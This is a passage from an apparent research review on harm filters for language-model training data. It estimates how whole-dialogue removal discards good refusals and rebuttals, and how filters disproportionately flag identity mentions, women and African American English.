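| 20 | 18.2% | 33.2% | 15.0 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 |

The second group loses about twice as much as the first at most of these lengths, but the amount lost grows as dialogues get longer. If the second group started with 10% of a collection of twenty-turn dialogues, removing every dialogue with a flagged turn would reduce its share of the collection to 8.3%, compared with 9.9% if the developer deleted only the flagged turns.

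The table applies the higher rate to every turn. If the filter over-flags a dialect that only the user writes in, the higher rate applies to only half the turns, and the loss over ten turns is 14% instead of 18.3%.

Some groups can also lose a larger share of their dialogues than others even when the filter wrongly flags everyone's turns at the same rate. At a false-flag rate of 1% per turn, people whose dialogues run to twenty turns lose 18.2% of them, while people who stop after five lose 4.9%. An audit that compares only per-turn rates would miss this difference.

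### Long conversations

The ShareChat figures show the effect of dialogue length in real data. The table uses OpenAI's model and the platform averages from Yan and colleagues. The third column averages the rates for user messages and replies.

| Platform | Exchanges per conversation | Messages flagged | Conversations flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 1.9 |
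| Grok | 3.7 | 5.2% | 11.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude | 4.5 | 2.9% | 7.7% | 2.7 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 3.8% | 10.3% | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 2.9% | 10.2% | 3.6 |

At a given rate of flagged messages, whole-dialogue removal discards a larger share of conversations on platforms where conversations are longer. The model flagged ChatGPT's messages just over half as often as Grok's, yet whole-dialogue removal would discard almost the same share of conversations from both. These figures include both correct and false flags, and five platforms are too few to fit a curve to.

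The evidence suggests that longer conversations contain more harm, but not much more. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) compared 946 toxic discussions among programmers with 123,811 others. The toxic ones had a median of four comments and the others three. An earlier study of about 900 discussions found a much larger difference, eleven against six. In the news comments that Yue and Vance studied, human raters found slightly less toxicity deeper in the threads.

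Long conversations are rare, so developers have few to spare. Only 3.7% of WildChat's conversations go beyond ten exchanges. Those have at least 22 messages each, so a filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages would discard more than a tenth of the harmless ones, compared with 1% of harmless single-exchange conversations. The full WildChat release averages 2.5 exchanges per conversation, and the public version of the larger WildChat-4.8M, which excludes toxic conversations, averages 1.6. Removal may explain some of the difference, but the larger collection also covers later conversations, so the comparison is weak evidence of the filter's effect.

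### Fiction and distress

Few studies have directly checked what the rule would remove. The closest is *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, for which Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) read 500 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M in which OpenAI's model had scored at least one message 0.25 or higher. They disagreed with the model in 8% of the conversations. They judged the message harmless in 4.6% and toxic only in some contexts in 3.4%. The model wrongly flagged one programmer's question, "how can I remove these children?", which referred to the "children" of an element in a web page. The rule would have discarded the coding help along with the question.

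If 4.6% of the 54,427 conversations that Zheng and colleagues counted as unsafe were also wrongly flagged, about 2,500 of the million conversations would be removed by mistake. That is a small loss, but the estimate is rough because Schneider and colleagues selected conversations by score rather than by the model's own flag. They also counted a conversation as correctly flagged even if everything outside the flagged turn was worth keeping.

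Fiction makes up a good part of the removed dialogues. Schneider and colleagues found the highest scores for sexual content, violence and harassment in role-play. A filter for sexual or violent text is meant to catch much of this material, so its removal follows from the developer's policy and isn't an error. Filters can also remove milder fiction. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation services, describes an earlier audit in which OpenAI's system flagged a substantial portion of television synopses, with higher rates for some genres. Synopses aren't dialogues, but people ask chatbots to write and discuss such plots.

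Gul and colleagues use a cruder filter, which drops any conversation that contains a "toxic string". Their strings include Natsuki, Sayori, Monika and Yuri, characters from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because they wanted to remove the output of one very active user. If the program matches the names alone, it also drops unrelated conversations, such as those about Yuri Gagarin.

How many conversations with people in distress are lost depends heavily on the filter, as the audit of counselling transcripts showed. But even an accurate filter can remove them. OpenAI's categories include intent to harm oneself, so a filter is right to flag a message in which a user tells a chatbot about such an intent. Removing the whole dialogue then discards the chatbot's reply, however helpful. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many of the conversations flagged for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M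 contain good support, so the size of this loss is unknown.

### Good replies to bad requests

The same problem affects refusals and corrections, and better filters make it worse. If $h$ of a dialogue's $n$ turns are harmful and the filter has recall $R$, the rule discards the dialogue with probability

$$P = 1-(1-R)^h(1-f)^{n-h}$$

A dialogue might contain one harmful request followed by seven harmless turns, in which the chatbot refuses and the user moves on. A filter that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns would discard 81% of such dialogues if its recall is 80%, and 95% if its recall is 95%.

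*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports how often automated classifiers wrongly flag rebuttals of hateful statements. The test used hateful statements, each paired with an expert's rebuttal. Rebuttals often repeat the words they object to. One, for example, quotes the charge that Jews are "born greedy" to explain that it comes from medieval stereotypes. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the rebuttals, a classifier trained on ToxiGen flagged 24%, and GPT-4 flagged 9%. The test was small, and each figure could be off by five to ten points.

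Across rebuttals of hate and misinformation combined, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 4.5% of those it had correctly identified as only mentioning the offensive words, and 15.8% of the rest.

Removing whole dialogues would discard many more rebuttals than those rates suggest, because each rebuttal is in the same dialogue as the hateful statement it answers. Perspective flagged 63% of the hateful statements. If it flags the two halves of a pair independently, the rule would discard 71% of the pairs. GPT-4 wrongly flagged fewer than half as many rebuttals as Perspective, but it flagged 80% of the hateful statements, so under the same assumption the rule would discard 82% of the pairs.

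In the LMSYS-Chat-1M chatbot logs, the counts for Llama-2-13B-chat imply that at least 94% of its conversations with a flagged user message have no flagged reply. The minimum is 77% for Claude 2 and 70% for GPT-4, but only 5% for Vicuna-33B. If a developer discards every flagged conversation, unflagged replies make up the largest share of the discarded data for the chatbots that behaved best. Some of those replies are surely harmful ones that the filter missed, and nobody has counted how many are good refusals.

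Other developers make a deliberate effort to create this kind of dialogue. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning the most harmful web pages in a large corpus into conversations in which an assistant explains why it refuses a request. *Command A* (2025), on Cohere's language model for businesses, notes that much of the model's safety training data shows refusals, which the team balances with harmless requests that sound like harmful ones. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI goes beyond refusal and trains models to give whatever safe help they can, such as a warning or a harmless alternative. A dialogue in which a chatbot does this well usually begins with a request that a filter should flag.

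The estimate that the rule would discard 70% or 80% of good corrections is an inference from measured false-flag rates on rebuttals and counts of flagged messages. None of these teams removed whole flagged dialogues from a collection and then asked people to judge what was removed.

### Why remove the whole dialogue at all?

The best reason to remove the whole dialogue is that the turns around a flagged one are often part of the same harm, and the filter may miss them. Schneider and colleagues point out that users follow up toxic requests with messages such as "Tell me more", which look harmless alone. In their sample, a sexual follow-up question that began with "more" scored 0.01. If a developer deleted only the flagged request, the follow-up would stay in the data, perhaps with an explicit answer.

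Having more turns to check makes a filter more likely to catch a harmful dialogue as well as to flag a harmless one. If its misses are independent, a filter that catches 80% of harmful turns will flag at least one of three harmful turns 99% of the time. Even OpenAI's older model, with a recall of only 11.7% on ToxicChat, would do so 31% of the time. The misses probably aren't independent, since a filter that misses a coded subject in one turn will tend to miss it in the next, so the true gain is smaller. Harmful turns also tend to cluster, which helps the developer. In ShareChat, a flagged conversation contains about three flagged messages on average, so removing the whole dialogue usually removes more than one suspect turn.

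Removing only the flagged turn can also mislead a model trained on the rest of the dialogue. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, then for help poisoning someone, and the chatbot refuses. Without the second request, the chatbot appears to refuse the recipe. Nobody seems to have measured how often such cuts produce misleading examples.

Rewriting a harmful turn is an alternative to deleting it, but *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) found that language models were much worse at removing toxicity from multi-turn conversations than from single messages. Strong models such as GPT-4o and Qwen-Max dropped below 56% on one of the main measures. Most models' output remained fluent, which makes any toxicity left in the text harder to notice.

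A developer must not keep certain material in any form, including sexual content about children. *Command A* reports removing websites known for child sexual exploitation before running any classifier on their pages. Classifiers alone are a poor safeguard against such text. Schneider and colleagues found that a request for a graphic sexual story about a 13-year-old had scored 0. If a filter flags any part of a dialogue for such content, the developer has no reason to save the rest, and occasionally losing a harmless dialogue to a false flag matters little.

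This argument is much stronger for some categories than for others. At the rates used earlier, discarding every dialogue with a flagged turn would remove 2.4% of harmless eight-turn dialogues if the rule covered one category, and 27% if it covered all thirteen. The argument is also stronger when dialogues are easy to replace. SODA's builders could have asked GPT-3.5 for more conversations to replace those they discarded, but a developer can't request another long, real conversation in which a chatbot talked someone through a crisis.

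## Are texts that mention particular groups flagged more often?

Whole-dialogue removal widens any gap in how often a filter wrongly flags different groups, so the size of those gaps matters. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, write that moderation systems have a history of wrongly flagging text both by and about marginalised groups. Text about a group is easier to study because researchers can search for identity mentions, which are words or names that refer to a social group or one of its members. Several filters flag harmless identity mentions too often, but the gaps vary a lot between filters, and some of the most striking figures count correct flags as well as wrong ones.

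### How a group's name becomes a sign of abuse

Early toxicity classifiers at Google's Jigsaw gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data. Human raters had labelled 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles as toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

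Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments containing a word that are toxic:

$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{toxic}) \, P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{word})}$$

About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). On this dataset, a classifier that flagged every comment with the word would be right more often than wrong. The same calculation gives roughly 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 11% for "black".

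A classifier that takes context into account could learn that "gay" is harmless in most sentences only if its training data includes enough harmless examples. "Queer" appeared in about 77 of the training comments, of which perhaps 40 were harmless. With so few examples, treating the word itself as abusive adds very little to the classifier's training error.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms into a set of template phrases. Half of the resulting 77,000 phrases were harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all ___"). Since the rest of the wording was the same for every term, any difference in error rates had to come from the terms. They summed up the differences as

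$$\sum_{t} \left| f - f_t \right|$$

where $f$ is the false-flag rate on all the phrases and $f_t$ is the rate on phrases containing term $t$. A classifier that treated every term alike would score zero, and a second sum does the same for misses.

The original classifier scored 74.1 for false flags. Each of the 51 terms can add at most 1, so a single classifier couldn't score above 51, and 74.1 is presumably the total for the ten copies that the team trained. The average gap would then be about 15 percentage points per term.

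The team also tested its explanation by adding 4,620 Wikipedia passages that used the affected terms harmlessly. The total fell to 52.9. Adding 4,620 random passages instead left it at 77.7, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms, not the extra data. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused part of the bias, though most of the gap remained.

The sum depends on the chosen threshold, and a measure that ignores thresholds can hide the problem. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example of a classifier that scores all comments containing "short" higher, toxic or not. Within each group of comments, a toxic one outscores a harmless one 93% of the time, so the classifier looks equally good for "short", "average" and "tall". In the combined data the figure drops to 79%, because harmless "short" comments outscore many toxic comments in the other groups. A dataset builder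 who applied a single threshold would remove too many "short" comments.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) continues this work with real comments. According to the paper, the choice of threshold can drastically change the measured bias. It recommends looking at several measures for each group.

### Moderation services in 2024

*Lost in Moderation* shows that commercial services had the same problem years later. Between March and August 2024, the audit team sent five services about five million queries, using four labelled datasets and text about eight groups. The table shows results for two of the datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hateful without using a slur. HateXplain contains short, explicit texts written by people.

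| Service | False-flag rate, ToxiGen | Miss rate, ToxiGen | False-flag rate, HateXplain | Miss rate, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

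The miss rate reported for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the statements in that test were hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and false-flag rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

Four of the five services flagged fairly little of the harmless text in ToxiGen but missed at least half of the hateful text (assuming OpenAI's true miss rate is 54%). On HateXplain, all five wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless texts. Whether a service seems too strict or too lenient therefore depends on how openly the test texts express hostility.

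The averages also hide large differences between groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. For statements about disabled people, it did worse than chance at ranking hateful text above harmless text.

Comparing groups this way has a weakness, because any filter will make more mistakes on a group if the dataset happens to contain more borderline sentences about it. To get around this, the audit team replaced the name of a marginalised group in a sentence with that of a dominant group and compared the scores. They did this for 34 pairs of words, in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 sentences from HateXplain.

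Most of the names for marginalised groups raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people. Words for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. An increase of 0.24 would push a sentence that scored 0.3 over a threshold of 0.5. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and words for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". Across groups and datasets, OpenAI's model seemed the least biased.

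The swaps showed no large effect for Muslims in Google's service, although the service wrongly flagged text about Muslims at an extremely high rate. The audit team suggests that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the flags. A swap test covers only the words on its list, so a good result doesn't rule out bias against a group.

The audit team also read 928 false flags, using a method that hides words and records how the score changes. In some otherwise neutral sentences, only the group's name had raised the score. These made up 6% of the false flags for Perspective, 15% for OpenAI, 18% for Google, 20% for Amazon and 27% for Microsoft. Descriptive statements about a group made up another 9% to 35%. Together, the two kinds accounted for more than half of Google's false flags and about a fifth to a third of the other services'. Other causes included harmless uses of slurs, replies to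 hateful remarks and dialect. The team thought 2% to 13% of the sentences were in fact hateful and had the wrong reference label.

Reliance on group names also helps explain why filters miss some hateful statements. A filter that has learned to look for "gay" or "Muslim" has fewer cues when a statement avoids the usual name or phrases the insult in friendly language. Words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed most to services letting hateful statements through. Across datasets, the services often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latino people. The result for Asian and Latino people is consistent with the swap test, in which the names of these two groups raised the score little or even lowered it.

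Hu gives one example of each kind of error from newer tests of general language models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged a harmless sentence in which a person disclosed something about themselves, and OLMo-2-7B did not flag a statement that excluded people without using a slur. These single examples are weak evidence, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most harmless text of any kind.

None of the four datasets in *Lost in Moderation* consists of chatbot dialogues, in which people talking about their own lives may mention their identity in several turns. Suppose a harmless dialogue has two such turns, and a filter wrongly flags each one independently at the same rate as it wrongly flagged harmless ToxiGen statements. If one flagged turn is enough to remove the whole dialogue, filtering would discard 11% of these dialogues with OpenAI's model and 63% with Google's. The real losses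 could be much smaller, because ordinary mentions are probably easier to classify than ToxiGen's statements. OpenAI has also replaced its model since the audit.

### Named people in web text

These tests use sentences that researchers chose for their difficulty, but Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, looked at ordinary web pages. They first surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see which filters developers use, and found that recent reports tend to describe harm filtering vaguely or not at all. Only four entries in their classification use a toxicity classifier: Qwen, Gemma, Yi-Lightning and OLMo with its Dolma corpus. Ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, appear under "not mentioned". The classification isn't completely reliable, since *Dolma* describes OpenAI's removal of erotic text from GPT-4's data. But reports generally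 give so little detail that outsiders can test only the filters that developers have made public or described well enough to rebuild.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each, found the names of people in them, and matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people built from Wikidata. The database gave each person's gender and origin, and the study divides origin into "Western" and "post-colonial". The post-colonial category includes some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions on average, and two thirds of the mentions were of Western men. The table shows what share of each group's mentions each filter removed.

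| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's fastText hate classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
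| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Each of the five harm filters removed the largest share of mentions from one of the two groups of women. C4's list removed mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men, and Dolma's classifier removed them three times as often. Perspective removed about 0.1% of each group's mentions. Its rate was slightly higher for Western women, but the difference was four or five mentions per sample, too few to count as evidence of bias.

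Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically reduce women's representation in training data. Most of the five filters clearly lower women's share of mentions, but only by a tiny amount. C4's list, which has the largest effect, would lower it from 21.5% to 21.2%.

The quality filters change the balance far more, and in the opposite direction. They keep pages that resemble either Wikipedia or web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The Reddit-based filter removed 44.6% of the mentions of Western men and 33.1% of those of Western women, which would raise women's share to 24.7%. Using both a quality filter and a harm filter could therefore leave women with a larger share of the mentions than in the raw web text.

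However, quality filtering cannot replace harm filtering. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text afterwards.

The study counts removals but has no reference labels, so it can't show how many were mistakes. Some of the gap between women and men seems to come from pornography. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which isn't among the five most common for Western women in the samples as a whole. A developer may well want to remove such pages, but doing so lowers the number of women in the data even if the filter makes no mistakes.

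Other removals look like errors. The second most frequent match from the Hatebase list was "married to", a phrase that could appear in almost anyone's biography. The most frequent match from C4's list was "dick", which is also a common short form of Richard. If the matching ignored capitalization, the list would have flagged sentences about men named Dick, and the true gap between women and men in sexual content would be wider than the table shows.

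People with Wikidata entries are also mostly public figures, and the study doesn't cover sentences about unnamed women, gay people or migrants. Stranisci and Hardmeier do cite earlier work that links the filtering of C4 to a loss of words referring to vulnerable groups.

### Words for gender and region

In the 2026 audit whose annotations earlier sections used, Stranisci and colleagues searched web sentences for mentions of gender and region of origin. They tested four filters (the C4 and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT) and three guard models (Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge). The table shows the share of sentences that each system flagged for some of the groups. It leaves out HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

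| Sentences mentioning | C4's list | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Non-binary people | 66.9% | 5.4% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 23.8% | 52.9% |
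| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

According to Stranisci and colleagues, filters and guard models flag mentions of marginalised groups too often, particularly transgender people, women and Central Americans. Their figures support this for C4's list and the three guard models, but the other three filters show no such pattern. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of Central Americans less often than mentions of people from almost any other region. Stranisci and colleagues also write that all three guard models flag mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men, but their table shows this only for Qwen3Guard.

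The three guard models show the same tendency on sentences about transgender people and women, though they often disagree about individual sentences. A developer who switched from one model to another would remove different sentences but would probably still remove more about women than about men.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only on sentences that at least one automatic filter had already flagged, so they are not false-flag rates for ordinary text. The earlier study of named people used ordinary web text and found much lower rates. C4's list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men in that study, compared with 47.3% of the sentences about men in this audit. For Dolma's classifier, the figures were 0.3% and 23.5%. The two studies define their groups differently, but that can hardly explain differences this large.

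Testing filters only on sentences that at least one filter has flagged can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose one filter flags 1% of ordinary sentences about group A and 1% of those about group B. Other filters flag another 1% of the sentences about group A and another 3% of those about group B. Among all the flagged sentences, the first filter flagged 50% of those about group A and 25% of those about group B, so it appears biased against group A even though it flags ordinary sentences about both groups at the same rate.

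The distortion can also make a real gap look smaller. C4's list removed text naming Western women 1.8 times as often as text naming Western men in ordinary web text, but in the audit it flagged sentences about women only 1.3 times as often as sentences about men. For Dolma's classifier, the ratio was 3 in web text and 1.1 in the audit. The table may understate the gaps between women and men, at least for these two filters. Nobody can work out the true ratios without the number of unflagged sentences about each group.

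Some of the groups are also very small. Stranisci and colleagues warn that the margins of error are wide for genderfluid and gender-nonconforming people, and the percentages for this group are all consistent with a sample of 55 sentences. If that is the sample size, Llama Guard's rate of 1.8% comes from a single flagged sentence.

The Central American result is the most extreme and the hardest to interpret. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American mentions, compared with 31.7% for the neighbouring Caribbean and 30.3% for North America. Nearly every Central American sentence contained a term from C4's list, whose most frequent matches in web text are sexual words, but hardly any contained a term from Hatebase.

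Near-identical advertisements, or pages from a few pornographic sites that label performers by nationality, could produce such uniform figures, but writing about the politics, food and football of seven countries would not. The flag rates can't confirm this explanation because they don't show how many websites the sentences came from. If a few sites supplied most of them, the sentences would not be independent observations, and the very strong statistical significance reported for this group would mean little. Counting the sites and removing near-duplicates would show whether this happened. Until someone does, the figure is weak evidence that filters react to the mention of Central Americans itself.

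### Would people keep the flagged sentences?

Two annotators read 500 of the audit's sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by the filters and 91.3% of those flagged by the guard models. Taken at face value, these figures mean that only about one flag in ten was correct.

That probably overstates the filters' errors, because the sample favoured sentences on which the systems disagreed. Sentences that every system flags are the most likely to be harmful, so annotators would probably keep a smaller share of a typical sample of flagged text.

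The annotators also considered what the data would lose without a sentence, as well as whether the sentence was harmful. Their most common reasons for keeping a sentence were practical information (76 sentences), political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37). All three guard models flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters, but an annotator wanted to keep it because removing it would lose a political viewpoint. A developer could accept that argument and still consider the flag correct under a policy against hostility to migrants.

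Such judgements can be unstable, as the examples about sex work show. The annotators marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, including an advertisement for interactive webcam shows. They marked 22 others to be kept because removal would make sex workers less visible, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad". All three guard models flagged both advertisements, and none of the four filters flagged either. The guard models were at least consistent, and it's hard to say which of the two flags should count as false.

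## Are texts in particular dialects and languages flagged more often?

Some filters flag harmless text in African American English far more often than other English, while others show little difference. This dialect bias can affect a text that mentions no social group, such as a Black teenager's message to a friend, because grammar and vocabulary can suggest who wrote it. Identity-mention bias, by contrast, affects texts that mention a group, such as a newspaper profile of a Black musician. Researchers have studied dialect bias mostly in African American English (some papers call it African American Language), which many but not all Black Americans speak. Several of the best-known figures depend on an unreliable method of recognising the dialect.

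### From annotators to classifiers

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The smaller has about 25,000 tweets, found by searching for terms from the Hatebase list and labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The larger has about 100,000 tweets, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

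Twitter users rarely state their race, so the team used an existing program to estimate each tweet's dialect. Its makers had trained it to associate words with populations, using 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. For each text, the program gives the probability of four categories: African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and "other". The probability of African American English correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42 in the smaller collection and with the "abusive" label at 0.35 in the larger one.

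Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly assigned a label, assuming the crowdworkers' labels are correct.

| Collection | Label wrongly assigned | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Smaller | None | 1.1% | 7.9% |
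| Larger | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Larger | None | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The first classifier labeled nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive. Both classifiers also failed to flag more White-aligned tweets than African American English tweets that the crowdworkers had marked as harmful (or, in the larger collection, as spam). The "hate speech" row shows the opposite pattern, so a developer who used the first classifier to remove only hate speech would have wrongly removed White-aligned tweets more often.

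The 46.3% comes from the smaller collection, which does not represent everyday writing. Its makers had searched for slurs, so crowdworkers labelled 77% of it offensive. On a broader set of 56 million tweets, the same classifier gave "offensive" an average probability of 38.7% for African American English and 18.5% for White-aligned English. Those tweets were unlabelled, so treating the gap as bias assumes that tweets in the two varieties are equally harmful on average, as the team acknowledges. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five labelled Twitter collections and found bias in the same direction with all five.

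Sap and colleagues checked whether a few very common swear words explained the correlations by recalculating them many times, each time leaving out the tweets that contained one particular word. Almost all of the correlations held up. The exception was the "hateful" label in the larger collection, whose correlation with African American English fell from 0.14 to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves.

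The team also tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw the program's estimate of its dialect, and a third was told that the writer was probably Black. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that it could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English. This fell to 33.1% with the dialect label and 30.1% with the note about race. The share of ratings in which workers found a tweet offensive themselves fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with the note about race, but did not change significantly with the dialect label.

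The experiment tested more than knowledge of the dialect, though, because both informed groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, and saw examples that count as harmless in African American English. Some workers may simply have followed these instructions. About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The result still shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer, which is information that a filter doesn't have if it receives only the text.

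Labels also depend on who assigns them. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later paper by Sap and others, compared annotators' toxicity ratings with their identities and beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language matched these annotators' ratings better than the ratings of annotators who scored low on the scale. A classifier that learns from such labels can over-flag Black writers and miss abuse against them.

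Biased labels also distort the measured error rates. If crowdworkers wrongly marked a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistake is scored as correct. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reduced this problem by using only African American annotators fluent in African American English to label tweets that used the dialect heavily. The paper tested emotion-detection models, not harm filters, but mistaking ordinary speech for anger is a similar error. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of those in African American English.

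Better annotators wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn and amplify a link between dialect and abuse even when all its training labels are correct, much as early classifiers learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

### What C4's word list removed

A word list can remove text in one dialect more often than another, even though it doesn't learn from annotators' labels. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made the same way but without the word list. They estimated dialect with the same program that Sap and colleagues used and assigned each document to its most probable dialect.

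| Variety of English | Documents removed by the list | Share of finished C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list began as a way to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, including some that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

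They also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention and measured how strongly each went with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(m, r) = \log \frac{P(m, r)}{P(m)\,P(r)}$$

Here $m$ means that a document contains the mention, and $r$ means that the list removed the document. The value is zero if the two are unrelated and rises as they occur together more often than chance predicts. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had higher values than words for race or ethnicity. When the team read a sample of 50 removed documents, it judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Some of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list removed a lot of harmless text, though most of the sampled documents did contain what it was meant to remove.

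Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web data. A later count with the same dialect program found 447,032 documents in African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. The dialect would still have been rare in C4 without the list, since the larger number is only 0.11% of the corpus.

Document length may not explain the gap. Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, and the removed documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the remaining ones. But in a large sample from another web corpus, documents classed as African American English were about a third shorter than White-aligned ones. If the same is true of C4, length would have narrowed the gap.

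### Sixteen filters and an unreliable dialect detector

That later count comes from *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), which looked for African American English in 12 pretraining corpora and then tested 16 filters. One detects English, one is Dolma's fastText toxicity classifier, and the other 14 assess text quality. The team ran them on 235,490 web texts that the dialect program had classed as African American English with a probability of at least 0.8, and on the same number of White-aligned texts.

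Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English texts worse scores on average, including the English detector and Dolma's toxicity classifier. Two of the three exceptions were quality filters that give higher scores to text that resembles Wikipedia. Only one of the 16 filters measures toxicity, so the result is much stronger evidence about quality filtering than about harm filtering.

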